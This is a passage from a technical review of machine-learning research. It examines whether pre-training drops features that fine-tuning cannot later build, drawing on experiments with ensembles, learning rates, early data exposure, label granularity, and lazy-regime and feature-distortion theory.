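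But the kept feature still has enough information to solve all four tasks. Its absolute value $|\varphi_1|$ is 1 at both positive points and 0 at both negative ones, so the rule "positive if $|\varphi_1| > 0.5$" solves each task and the mixture. Two ReLU units can compute this value, since $|\varphi_1| = \mathrm{ReLU}(\varphi_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\varphi_1)$. The counterexample therefore works only if the classifier on top of the frozen features has to be linear, because adding one small hidden layer would remove the failure without recovering $\varphi_2$.

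Yang and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that even full fine-tuning acts like a linear probe on a larger, fixed set of features. They imagine the four points in the space of those features, where fine-tuning cannot add a non-linear function such as $|\varphi_1|$. The counterexample therefore applies to full fine-tuning only to the extent that this approximation holds.

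That pre-training drops $\varphi_2$ is a further assumption. A classifier can reach the highest accuracy without $\varphi_2$, but networks train on cross-entropy, and in this mixture the linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy uses both features. When $b = 0$, both negative points have the same score. The point $(0,+1)$ has a weight of 0.275 and outweighs $(0,-1)$, which has a weight of 0.225 and pulls $b$ the opposite way, so $b$ moves away from zero. The same happens to $a$. Something other than cross-entropy therefore has to remove $\varphi_2$, and Yang and colleagues point to a bias towards few features that comes from large training steps, weight decay and early stopping. They call their account of the research on large steps an oversimplification.

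Both features are useful in the mixture from the beginning, so the counterexample is about dropped features and does not show that a network would struggle to learn a feature absent from the mixture.

### How much accuracy do dropped features cost?

As evidence from real networks, Yang and colleagues cite Kirichenko and colleagues' results on two-part images, in the version where the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group of test images was 94% for clothing and 81% for vehicles with a linear probe on the frozen network, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly on the harder feature. Yang and colleagues attribute the gaps of 3 and 9 points to features that pre-training lost and a linear probe cannot recover.

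Some of the gap may come from other differences between the probe and the directly trained networks. Those networks were trained and tested on images with the top half blacked out, while the probe's images contained misleading digits. The probe also learned from at most a fifth of the training data.

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone and then fitted a probe for the bottom half. The probe reached 92.1% on clothing. The 94% is barely higher, so it is weak evidence of what the network kept from its pre-training images. On vehicles, the control reached only 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had evidently learned a good deal about vehicles from pre-training on the combined images, though perhaps not everything.

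Yang and colleagues also cite a comparison in which supervised models, trained directly on genomic tasks, beat eight large pre-trained genomic models on average. The best supervised model scored 0.761 and the best pre-trained one 0.725. The models also differ in design, so the comparison is weak evidence that pre-training dropped any particular feature.

Experiments that combine several networks are more informative. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained four copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds and joined their final activations into one list. They fitted linear probes for other datasets, including iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

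| Pre-trained on ImageNet | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5M | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 |
| One network, twice as wide | 93.9M | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375M | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained jointly | 94M | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94M | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 |

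The four separate networks beat the single network of equal size by about 9 points on iNaturalist but by only 0.6 points on ImageNet. They also give the probe twice as many features as the single network does, which may explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because the network that is four times as wide scores only 38.71%. The separate networks also beat the same four networks trained jointly by about 5 points. In joint training, one of the four did nearly all the learning, roughly as starvation would predict.

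Zhang and Bottou explain the contrast between the datasets with a simple definition. Let $C_P^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach on data $P$ with the set of features $\Phi$. A set $\Phi_1$ contains information that $\Phi_2$ lacks if

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) < C_P^*(\Phi_2)$$

If two sets of features each achieve the lowest possible loss on $P$, combining them cannot lower that loss. But whether two sets are interchangeable depends on the data. Two networks can be interchangeable on ImageNet and still contain quite different information about plant species.

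The claimed 9% gain without extra pre-training compute comes from a newer experiment by Yang and colleagues that held the total amount of training roughly constant. They trained one ResNet-50 for 450,000 steps and four others for 100,000 steps each. On iNaturalist, the single network reached 33.7% accuracy and the four together reached 42.9%, a difference of 9.2 percentage points. Five networks trained for 80,000 steps each together reached 46.2%. On ImageNet, the single network and the four together were almost equal, at 78.4% and 78.3%.

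The saving applies only to pre-training, since running four networks still takes four times as much compute as running one. The comparison also leaves out a single network stopped after 100,000 steps, so some of the gain could come from stopping early, if longer training on ImageNet removes features that other tasks need.

Some evidence suggests that training removes features. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during a single training run with large steps and combined their activations. On tasks with only a few examples per class, the combined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot. The network had apparently learned useful features and later lost them.

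In each of these experiments, all the combined networks learned from the same dataset, so any feature that one network learned and another missed was available to both. The gains therefore come from recovering dropped features. Combining networks does not help in the same way with a feature absent from that dataset, because none of the networks had a reason to learn it.

When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned all the weights of the combined network together, it performed poorly. It did much better when they fine-tuned each network separately, froze them all and trained a new linear classifier on their joined activations. They suspect that joint fine-tuning drops features from the representation, as pre-training does.

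### Training settings change how many features survive

Weight decay, which developers use to improve accuracy on the training task, can make a representation less useful for other tasks. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then fitted a linear probe for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the probe's accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered the probe's accuracy by only about 3 points.

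The learning rate matters too. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset with 16 features, each of which was enough to classify every example. The features had the same statistical distribution, so none was easier to learn or more useful than another. The researchers trained a small network on this dataset, then tested it on inputs that each contained only one feature.

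With low learning rates, the network scored about equally on all 16 features but learned none reliably. With rates slightly too high for training to converge, one feature stood out clearly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues describe this as selecting only one feature in their poster on the same study. Test accuracy was highest in this range. Even higher rates made the network worse at learning any feature.

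The dominant feature varied between runs, as one would expect from the multi-view theorem. The imbalance also persisted after the researchers lowered the learning rate and continued training. They call this second stage fine-tuning, but it used the same data and task, so it does not show how hard the neglected features would be to learn for a new task that needs them.

A low learning rate may not stop a network from dropping features. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found that a low learning rate left the early and middle layers of a ResNet-18 very close to their random starting values. A network that responds weakly to all 16 features may therefore have learned hardly any features, rather than preserved many.

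Networks trained on real photographs did not always rely most on the simplest feature. Sadrtdinov and colleagues separated the CIFAR-10 test images into background colour and coarse, medium and fine detail. At the best learning rates, a ResNet-18 relied mainly on medium detail, which is especially useful for recognising objects, rather than on the simpler background colour or coarse detail. A vision transformer used both coarse and medium detail but relied more on coarse detail. The features a network keeps therefore depend on its design and training settings as well as on how easy each feature is to learn.

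## How much does it help if a feature already appears in pre-training?

A network may not keep a feature even if the pre-training data include some examples of it. Early examples can still help the network learn the feature faster during fine-tuning, which matters most when fine-tuning is short. In two sets of language-model experiments that continued fine-tuning until it stopped helping, early exposure lowered the final loss on the new material by at most about 5%. It more consistently reduced how much of that material the models forgot during later training.

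### How long a weak feature takes to grow

Suppose that a feature passes through two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, so that the network responds to it with strength $u = ab$. Let $s$ be the strength that the training data call for, and let the two weights start out equal. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(s-u)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $b(s-u)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(s-u)$, which gives

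$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

A weak feature grows slowly because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Starting from $u_0$, the feature reaches half its target after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

With $s=1$, this takes 2.3 time units from a starting strength of $10^{-2}$, 6.9 from $10^{-6}$ and 13.8 from $10^{-12}$. Learning therefore takes only six times as long when the starting strength is ten billion times smaller. The network can still learn the absent feature, but later, unless both weights are exactly zero. If training stops after 10 time units, the feature that started at $10^{-12}$ has a strength of only 0.0005, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the network cannot learn it.

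This delay is much shorter than in the race between wheels and headlights, where it was roughly one divided by the starting strength. The two-weight model is a favourable case, because with three equal weights in a row, the growth rate becomes $3u^{4/3}(s-u)$, and a feature that starts at $10^{-12}$ needs about 10,000 time units.

Weight decay makes the start weaker. If it shrinks each weight at the rate $L$ and the pre-training data never contain the feature, then $u$ falls to $u_0e^{-2LT}$ after pre-training of length $T$. Inserting this into the formula for $t_{1/2}$ adds a delay of about

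$$\frac{LT}{s}$$

if we ignore decay during fine-tuning. With $L = 0.01$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $s = 1$, the extra delay is 10 time units. A fine-tuning run of that length, one hundredth as long as pre-training, would only bring the feature back to the strength it had at random initialisation.

Now let a share $p$ of the pre-training data carry the feature. Its growth during pre-training becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\big[p(s-u) - L\big]$$

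While $u$ is small, the feature grows only if $ps > L$. In the example, this means the share must exceed 1%. Every case in the table starts at $u_0 = 0.01$.

| Share of pre-training data with the feature | Strength after pre-training | Fine-tuning time to half the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 12.3 |
| 0.5% | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 7.3 |
| 1% | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

A feature that appears in 1% of the pre-training data barely avoids decaying, while one that appears in 2% is half learned before fine-tuning begins. Smaller shares also help, because they slow the decay. These percentages don't carry over to language models, because developers usually train those with AdamW. This optimiser rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a rare feature's updates may not be proportionally small.

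### Strong features come first

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues analyse a two-layer network with many such features in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). The network has no activation function, so it computes a linear map. Each feature is a direction in the input, and its singular value in a task is the strength the task requires. They assume that all tasks share the same directions and differ only in the strengths, which lets each feature grow independently, like $u$ above.

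A network of this kind that starts from tiny weights learns its features one after another, in descending order of singular value. This is because, in the formula for $t_{1/2}$, the waiting time for a given tiny start is inversely proportional to $s$, so the network learns a feature with strength 2 in half the time it takes to learn one with strength 1.

Feng and colleagues follow the network through pre-training, fine-tuning on a target task and further fine-tuning on another task. Some features have the same high strength throughout, and the network learns them first. "Inconsistent" features occur in every task but have a different strength in the target task. "Specialised" features occur only in the target data, where they have strength $\beta$. Without early exposure, these features are absent from pre-training.

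Mixing a share $\alpha$ of target data into pre-training gives the specialised features an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. The network learns them before an inconsistent feature if

$$\alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)\sigma_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\sigma_{\text{target}}$$

where the two $\sigma$ are the strengths of the inconsistent feature in the pre-training and target tasks. Take $\sigma_{\text{pre}} = 0.5$, $\sigma_{\text{target}} = 2$ and $\beta = 8$. At a share of 10%, the specialised feature has an effective strength of 0.8 and the inconsistent one 0.65, so the specialised feature comes first. The order reverses at shares below about 7.7%.

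If pre-training stops before the network learns the inconsistent features, fine-tuning on the target task has to rely on the specialised ones. A network without early exposure has learned the inconsistent features instead, and fine-tuning can improve it only by changing their strengths. The later task also uses those features, so training on it changes their strengths again and destroys what the network had learned about the target. This training doesn't change the specialised features, because the later task's data don't vary along those directions and so produce no gradient there.

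The theorem supports the selection account less strongly than it seems to, because its conclusion that the network without early exposure never learns the specialised features in fine-tuning depends on an idealisation. Pre-training leaves these features with a tiny strength, which the proof then sets to exactly zero. If each weight instead starts at $e^{-\tau}$, as it does in the paper's pre-training, the formula for $t_{1/2}$ gives a waiting time of about $\tau/\beta$, which is roughly how long pre-training takes to learn a feature of the same strength from scratch. The network would then learn the feature in fine-tuning, but only if fine-tuning lasted about that long.

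The result also requires pre-training to stop at the right moment. With more time, the network with early exposure would also learn the inconsistent features, which fine-tuning could then change. The assumptions in the appendix contradict each other. One requires every inconsistent feature to gain more than $2\beta$ in strength between pre-training and the target task. Its strength in the mixture is then above $2\alpha\beta$, so a specialised feature at $\alpha\beta$ could never overtake it. Dropping that condition and requiring a smaller final error seems to repair the proof, and the numbers above follow this version. The theorem is best read as describing a possible mechanism for forgetting.

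### Early exposure protects against forgetting

Feng and colleagues also trained language models in the same three stages. They pre-trained their smaller model, which had 135 million parameters (weights), on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, a collection of web text. They then fine-tuned it on MusicPile, a music dataset, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry text. For some models, pre-training also included one pass through part or all of the music data. They measured each model's loss on unseen text, where a lower loss means the model predicts the next token better.

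In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on music until their loss on unseen music stopped falling. Models with and without music in their pre-training data reached nearly the same loss, whether the music data contained 30, 150 or 300 million tokens. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pre-training had lower loss on music.

This is evidence against a strong form of the selection account, in which fine-tuning cannot supply what the model missed in pre-training. If that were true, the models without early exposure should have done worse at music straight away. The test is limited because C4 contains some writing about music, and because two models can reach the same loss with different features. The difference in forgetting suggests that the models learned the music differently, consistent with the theorem, but the researchers did not examine the features directly.

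The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once. They varied how much of that data appeared in pre-training. Moving music into pre-training made the loss worse right after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage, so timing matters even when total exposure is equal. A developer who wants good results at both points has to compromise on how much music to move.

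The benefit appeared in all four combinations of subjects that the researchers tried with the small model, across a range of learning rates and other settings. The benefit was less consistent in a model with a billion parameters. When that model learned to follow instructions from the FLAN dataset, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining this skill and learning the final task, although the model retained more of its general ability.

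Results from OLMo-2-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, support the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues took the version its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and trained it further on chemistry. It forgot least on the instruction examples that the pre-trained model had already predicted well. Among examples with similar losses before the chemistry training, it forgot these familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't control which examples were familiar, so some of the familiar ones may simply be easier to retain.

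### Repeating a small dataset throughout pre-training

Researchers at a data-curation company tested much heavier exposure. They pre-trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, replacing 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of it with text from a specialised dataset. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant around 33 passes over it. They then trained every model, including one pre-trained only on general text, on the specialised data until the test loss stopped falling, and used a search to tune the learning rate.

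| | Music | Mathematical proofs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in final test loss | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Saving in pre-training tokens for the same loss | 1.75× | 1.56× | 1.40× |
| Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed | 81% | 133% | 23% |

For music and proofs, early exposure reduced loss about as much as tripling the size of the model. The last row compares the smaller model, which had early exposure, with a larger one that did not, and the smaller model did better on proofs. Early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice mathematics problems and up to 4 points on music theory questions.

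These results differ from those of Feng and colleagues, who found almost no gain before the later fine-tuning stage. The company's model was larger and was trained on the specialised data dozens of times in pre-training, whereas Feng and colleagues' model was trained on it at most once. Either difference could explain the gain. In the company's experiments, the benefit of early exposure also increased with model size.

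Extra passes alone are not enough. The model without early exposure had no limit on its fine-tuning passes, but its test loss began to rise after about five. Even a model that had already made 33 passes over the music in pre-training overfitted less during fine-tuning than one trained on it for the first time. The researchers think the surrounding general text prevents the model from memorising the small dataset. This would explain the gain even if the model without early exposure lacked no feature. They also suggest that the mixture leads to different representations, but they did not test this by looking inside the models.

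Another of their experiments comes closer to varying whether a feature is present. They trained 160-million-parameter models to translate from English to Japanese and varied how much ordinary Japanese text the pre-training data contained. Including translated sentence pairs in pre-training lowered the final loss by about 2% when 10% of the ordinary text was Japanese. The reduction grew to about 5% as the Japanese share fell to 0.1%, and then levelled off.

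This is the pattern one would expect if early exposure supplies something the rest of the data lack. The harm from late exposure was also limited. Even with no ordinary Japanese text, a model first trained on the language in fine-tuning had a loss only about 5% higher. However, it had a billion tokens of translated text to learn from, and a model with a few million might have done much worse.

### When early exposure backfires

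Too many passes over a small dataset eventually hurt. To predict when, the company's researchers split the test loss into the training loss and the gap between test and training loss. For a fixed share of specialised data and $T$ tokens of pre-training, they fitted

$$\ell_{\text{test}}(T) = AT^{-k} + C + GT^{\,g}$$

The first two terms describe the training loss, which keeps falling towards $C$, and the last describes overfitting, which keeps growing. All the constants except $A$ depend on the share. Setting the slope to zero gives the point at which further training starts to do harm:

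$$T^* = \left(\frac{kA}{gG}\right)^{1/(k+g)}$$

A larger share makes the model learn the subject faster but also overfit sooner. In the music experiments, the best share was 10% for pre-training runs under 30 billion tokens, 5% for intermediate lengths, and 2% beyond about 240 billion. The formula, fitted to runs with shares up to 5%, correctly predicted that the run with 10% would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes over the music data. A second formula estimates how much further fine-tuning will lower the loss, so developers can use a few small runs to choose a share.

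Small datasets reach this point sooner. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music instead of 300 million, early exposure still helped after 40 billion tokens of pre-training. From 120 billion onwards the benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, because even a 0.1% share repeats 3 million tokens 67 times over a run of 200 billion. For the 30-million-token dataset, adding music only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1% share (about seven passes), worked better, but with 3 million tokens the model still overfitted badly on this schedule.

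### How much of the gain comes from the training schedule?

When new data arrive only in fine-tuning, the general data disappear at the same time, the learning rate jumps, and the optimiser loses its running record of past gradients. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, varied some of these factors separately. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, mostly from C4. The target data were 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. They measured improvements as data efficiency, where a gain of 2× means that the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

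First they removed the break between the stages by using one continuous schedule, without resetting the optimiser or raising the learning rate again. The learning rate stayed constant until the last 10% of training, then fell. All the target data still came at the end, but this change alone raised data efficiency by 9.92× for code, 6.37× for mathematics and 2.77× for instructions.

They then took this schedule as the new baseline and mixed general text into the final stage, a technique known as replay. In a further search, they also let some of the target data appear earlier.

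| Gain in data efficiency over the continuous schedule | Code | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 1.53× | 1.85× | 2.06× |
| Replay and early exposure, best combination | 1.53× | 2.49× | 4.80× |

C4 filters out code, so of the three subjects, code was the closest to being absent from it. If the selection account is right, code should have benefited most from early exposure. But early exposure gave code no improvement beyond replay, while it did help with mathematics and instructions, which overlap more with ordinary web text. For all three subjects, early exposure helped less than changing the schedule did.

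The threshold idea may still be consistent with these results. A single pass over 4 million tokens is only 0.1% of the training data, which may be too little to establish new features for code. Features for mathematics and instructions could already have some support from C4 and need only a little more training. Kotha and Liang did not test this explanation, and they measured only the loss. Their results do show that a difference caused by the schedule could easily be mistaken for the effect of a missing feature.

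Replay cannot account for all of the gain in the company's music experiments, because a model with early exposure and no replay clearly beat one with 10% replay but no early exposure.

### The same images with finer labels

Earlier work on image classifiers changed the pre-training labels but kept the same images. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs can rely on features that most dogs share, while one that has to name the breed also needs the features that distinguish a poodle from a beagle.

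Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, used this example to explain why finer labels help, and a later version of the work, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), gives the argument in more detail. They study a two-layer ReLU network with two broad classes, each made up of $k$ subclasses. Every training image contains one feature common to its class and one specific to its subclass:

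1. At random initialisation, each feature has a few units that respond to it, and the network responds about equally strongly to common and specific features.
2. With broad labels, a common feature appears in $k$ times as many training images as any specific one. The response to it therefore grows about $k$ times faster.
3. Once the common features classify the images well, the cross-entropy gradient fades. The specific features are still about $k$ times weaker, and the network barely responds to them.
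4. With subclass labels, the output for poodles learns from poodle pictures, in which the common and the specific feature are equally frequent. Both grow at a similar rate.

The network with broad labels then misclassifies a constant fraction of test images that lack the common feature, for any training time the theorem covers, while the network with subclass labels classifies almost all of them correctly. The theorem exaggerates the effect by assuming that every training image contains the common feature. The specific features are present in the training images, but the network with broad labels fails to learn them.

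Tests on 500,000 photographs from iNaturalist separate the benefit of finer labels from that of longer training. The task was to sort plants and animals into 11 broad groups. A ResNet-34 trained once on the 11 labels had an error of 5.87%. A second full round of training on the same labels reduced the error to 5.25%. When the first round instead used 1,103 finer labels, the error after the second round was 4.79%. Extra training lowered the error by 0.62 percentage points, and finer labels lowered it by a further 0.46.

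Even finer labels brought no further gain, and the error was 4.84% with 6,485 labels. The labels also had to be meaningful, since random ones raised the error above 6%. On ImageNet, the researchers created finer labels by automatically grouping similar pictures within each class. These labels did not help, and the researchers suspect that each group contained too few pictures.

A larger experiment shows how much fine-tuning can recover. The researchers pre-trained a vision transformer on 12.7 million photographs from ImageNet-21k, with labels ranging from very fine to very broad. They then adapted it to the 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet by training a linear probe or fine-tuning all the weights. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

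| Number of labels in pre-training | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 81.45 | 82.51 |
| 5,995 | 78.33 | 81.28 |
| 2,281 | 75.66 | 80.26 |
| 519 | 68.95 | 77.53 |
| 160 | 63.65 | 75.53 |
| 38 | 57.35 | 72.75 |

With a linear probe, performance is 24.1 points lower with the broadest labels than with the finest. Full fine-tuning narrows the gap to 9.8 points, making up about 60% of what the frozen representation lacked. The network must have changed its features to do this.

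The remaining gap is harder to interpret. The finest labels had an extra advantage because the 1,000 target classes largely come from the same set of labels. Fine-tuning also lasted only eight passes over the data, and the three networks with the broadest labels did best at the highest learning rate tested. Accuracy for the network with 38 labels rose from 53.68% at the lowest rate to 72.75% at the highest. A longer run or an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap further. But pre-training with around 1,000 labels on about ten times as many photographs as ordinary ImageNet contains gave hardly better results than training on ordinary ImageNet from scratch.

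## Can fine-tuning build a missing feature in theory?

Whether fine-tuning can build a missing feature depends on whether the network's internal features can change. If the network only learns new ways to add up fixed features, it cannot learn some missing features, however much data it gets. But a network can learn a missing feature from fairly little data if one unused unit can change direction, at least under the conditions of a 2026 theorem.

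### The argument from small weight changes

The argument that fine-tuning cannot add features starts from the observation that fine-tuned weights often end up close to the pre-trained ones. Let $w_0$ be the pre-trained weights and $w$ the fine-tuned ones. If they are close enough, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}(x;w_0)\,(w_j - w_{0,j})$$

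Each derivative measures how much the output for $x$ would change if weight $j$ changed slightly. We compute the derivatives at the pre-trained weights, so they stay the same throughout fine-tuning. Only the differences $w_j - w_{0,j}$ change, and the output depends on them linearly, so fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear model with the derivatives as its features. This is the lazy regime, and we call the derivatives "gradient features" to distinguish them from the activations.

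The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these gradient features:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}(x;w_0)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}(x';w_0)$$

With a squared-error loss and very small steps, gradient descent changes the output for any input $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the training examples and their labels. Suppose a striped triangle and a dotted triangle have the same gradient features. Every training step then changes both outputs by the same amount, so fine-tuning can never teach the network to tell them apart.

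Yang and colleagues use this expansion to extend their two-feature counterexample from linear probing to full fine-tuning. They cite *How fine can fine-tuning be?* by Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) for the claim that the weights stay close to their pretrained values. Their own experiments use only linear probes, so they don't test whether full fine-tuning behaves linearly.

If the approximation does hold, fine-tuning can be unable to build a missing feature. Take a two-layer network $f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. Suppose the new task needs the feature $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the input's component along a direction perpendicular to every $w_i$. The gradient feature for an output weight $a_i$ is the activation $\sigma(w_i^\top x)$. For an incoming weight $w_{ik}$, it is $a_i x_k$ when unit $i$ is active and zero otherwise. Since $z$ doesn't affect which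 units are active, each gradient feature is a straight-line function of $z$ with the rest of the input fixed, and so is any weighted sum of them. But $\sigma(z)$ bends at zero. With Gaussian inputs, the best straight line leaves about 27% of the variance of $\sigma(z)$ unexplained, even with unlimited data.

### Where the argument can fail

A small change in the weights can replace one feature with another. For example, a unit with incoming weights $(0.001, 0)$ and an output weight of 1,000 contributes $\max(0, x_1)$ to the output. If training changes its incoming weights to $(0, 0.001)$, they move a distance of only 0.0014, but the unit now contributes $\max(0, x_2)$.

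The first-order expansion gets this wrong because it treats the unit as active wherever $x_1$ is positive. For the input $(-1, 1)$, it predicts a contribution of 0, but the true contribution is 1.

In one experiment by Boursier and Flammarion, the hidden layer has 20 trained units, each with 500 incoming weights of typical size 1, and one unused unit with weights of typical size 0.001. Turning the unused unit by 90 degrees would change the layer's weights by only about 0.03% of their overall length. The linear approximation requires the gradient features to stay nearly constant, and we can't tell whether they do from how far the weights move in total.

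Another problem with the evidence from linear probes is that even lazy fine-tuning can do things that a probe cannot. A probe on a two-layer network with 21 hidden units can use only 21 activations. If the input has 500 dimensions, lazy fine-tuning can use 10,521 gradient features, one for each weight.

For example, suppose $x_1$ measures how triangular a shape is, $x_2$ measures how striped it is, and the network has a single unit with the activation $\max(0, x_1)$. A probe can only rescale this activation. But the gradient features include $x_2$ whenever the unit is active, so lazy fine-tuning can train the network to output how striped a triangle is.

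### Could a lazy network transfer anything?

The lazy regime also has trouble explaining why pre-training helps at all. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel and GP for Gaussian process) considers a very wide network that is lazy from its random initialisation onwards. The output sums contributions from a huge number of hidden units, so training can change it by changing each unit only slightly. As the network gets wider, the change in each unit's response shrinks towards zero. A car detector would therefore have to exist before training, which the post considers extremely unlikely. Pre-training then creates no features for fine-tuning to reuse and only moves the starting point of the linear fit.

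In the comments, the author softens the claim from no transfer to the minimum possible transfer. Eyes have to be related to the output in the same way in both tasks, not just matter in both.

A linear model shows how weak this kind of transfer is. Suppose pre-training learns the coefficients $\beta$ and the new task needs $-\beta$, so both tasks use the same features with opposite signs. With fewer examples than coefficients, gradient descent corrects $\beta$ only along the directions that the examples cover. Along the other directions, the coefficients stay at $\beta$ and are wrong by $2\beta$. A model that started from zero would be wrong by only $\beta$ along those directions, so pre-training makes the squared error on new data four times as large.

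The author also describes a comparison between ordinary training and a linear fit on the gradient features of the untrained network. The linear fit was 0.5% less accurate on handwritten digits, 13% less accurate on the small photographs of CIFAR, and 18% less accurate on a subset of ImageNet. Using much wider networks narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Random initial features are apparently good enough for simple tasks but not for harder ones.

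These arguments count against lazy pre-training, but a network could still learn features in pre-training and become lazy in fine-tuning, because its gradient features would then reflect what it learned earlier. For example, Maddox and colleagues pre-trained a network in the ordinary way and then used the trained network's tangent kernel to adapt it to other tasks. This combination is close to a mathematical version of the selection account, so the important question is how lazy fine-tuning is.

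### How fine-tuning distorts features

Ordinary fine-tuning measurably changes a network's features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten test sets that differ systematically from the fine-tuning data. In one of these tests, the network learned the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears.

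| Average accuracy | Same kind of data as in fine-tuning | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate than probing on familiar kinds of data and about 7 points less accurate on shifted data. To explain the lower accuracy on shifted data, Kumar and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ combines them. Training changes $B$ only along directions that occur in the fine-tuning inputs, but a change in $v$ affects the output for all inputs.

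For example, let $B$ start as the single row $(1, 1)$, let the correct output be $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and let every fine-tuning input have $x_2 = 0$. A probe keeps $B$ fixed and learns $v = 2$, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes both $v$ and the first entry of $B$, and ends with $v \approx 1.25$ and $B \approx (1.6, 1)$. The output is then $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2 \neq 0$. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change to $B$ "feature distortion".

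They prove that when the pre-trained features are good enough, this error on shifted data persists throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping does not prevent it. In their experiments, even when they used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for probing.

Accuracy alone can't prove that the features changed, but the researchers also measured how far the activations moved. On the dataset with the bears, the average distance between activations before and after full fine-tuning was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of pictures and 0.0167 for shifted ones. When they trained the final layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. That method also had the best average accuracy on both kinds of data.

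Much of the change in ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from starting with an untrained final layer, rather than from needing different features. Kumar and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can correct imperfect features in their linear model, which gives it an advantage over probing on familiar data. But correcting a feature that pre-training has nearly learned is easier than building an absent one, and their experiments did not test whether fine-tuning can build one.

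### Starting weights can favour old or new features

Anguita and colleagues analyse cases between purely lazy fine-tuning and fine-tuning that freely builds new features. In their network, every input dimension has its own hidden weight and output weight, much like the two-weight model in the previous section. A dimension is "old" if it was relevant to pre-training and "new" otherwise.

With few fine-tuning examples, many combinations of dimensions fit the data equally well. Gradient descent chooses among them as if each dimension had a cost, and it ends with the combination that has the lowest total cost. The cost of dimension $d$ depends on a starting size

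$$s_d = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2$$

Here $\beta_d$ is the strength of the dimension after pre-training, and $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pre-training. The relative scale $\lambda$ compares the two layers' weights before pre-training. It is negative when the output weights are larger and positive when the hidden weights are larger. After pre-training, the researchers reset all output weights to the size $\gamma$.

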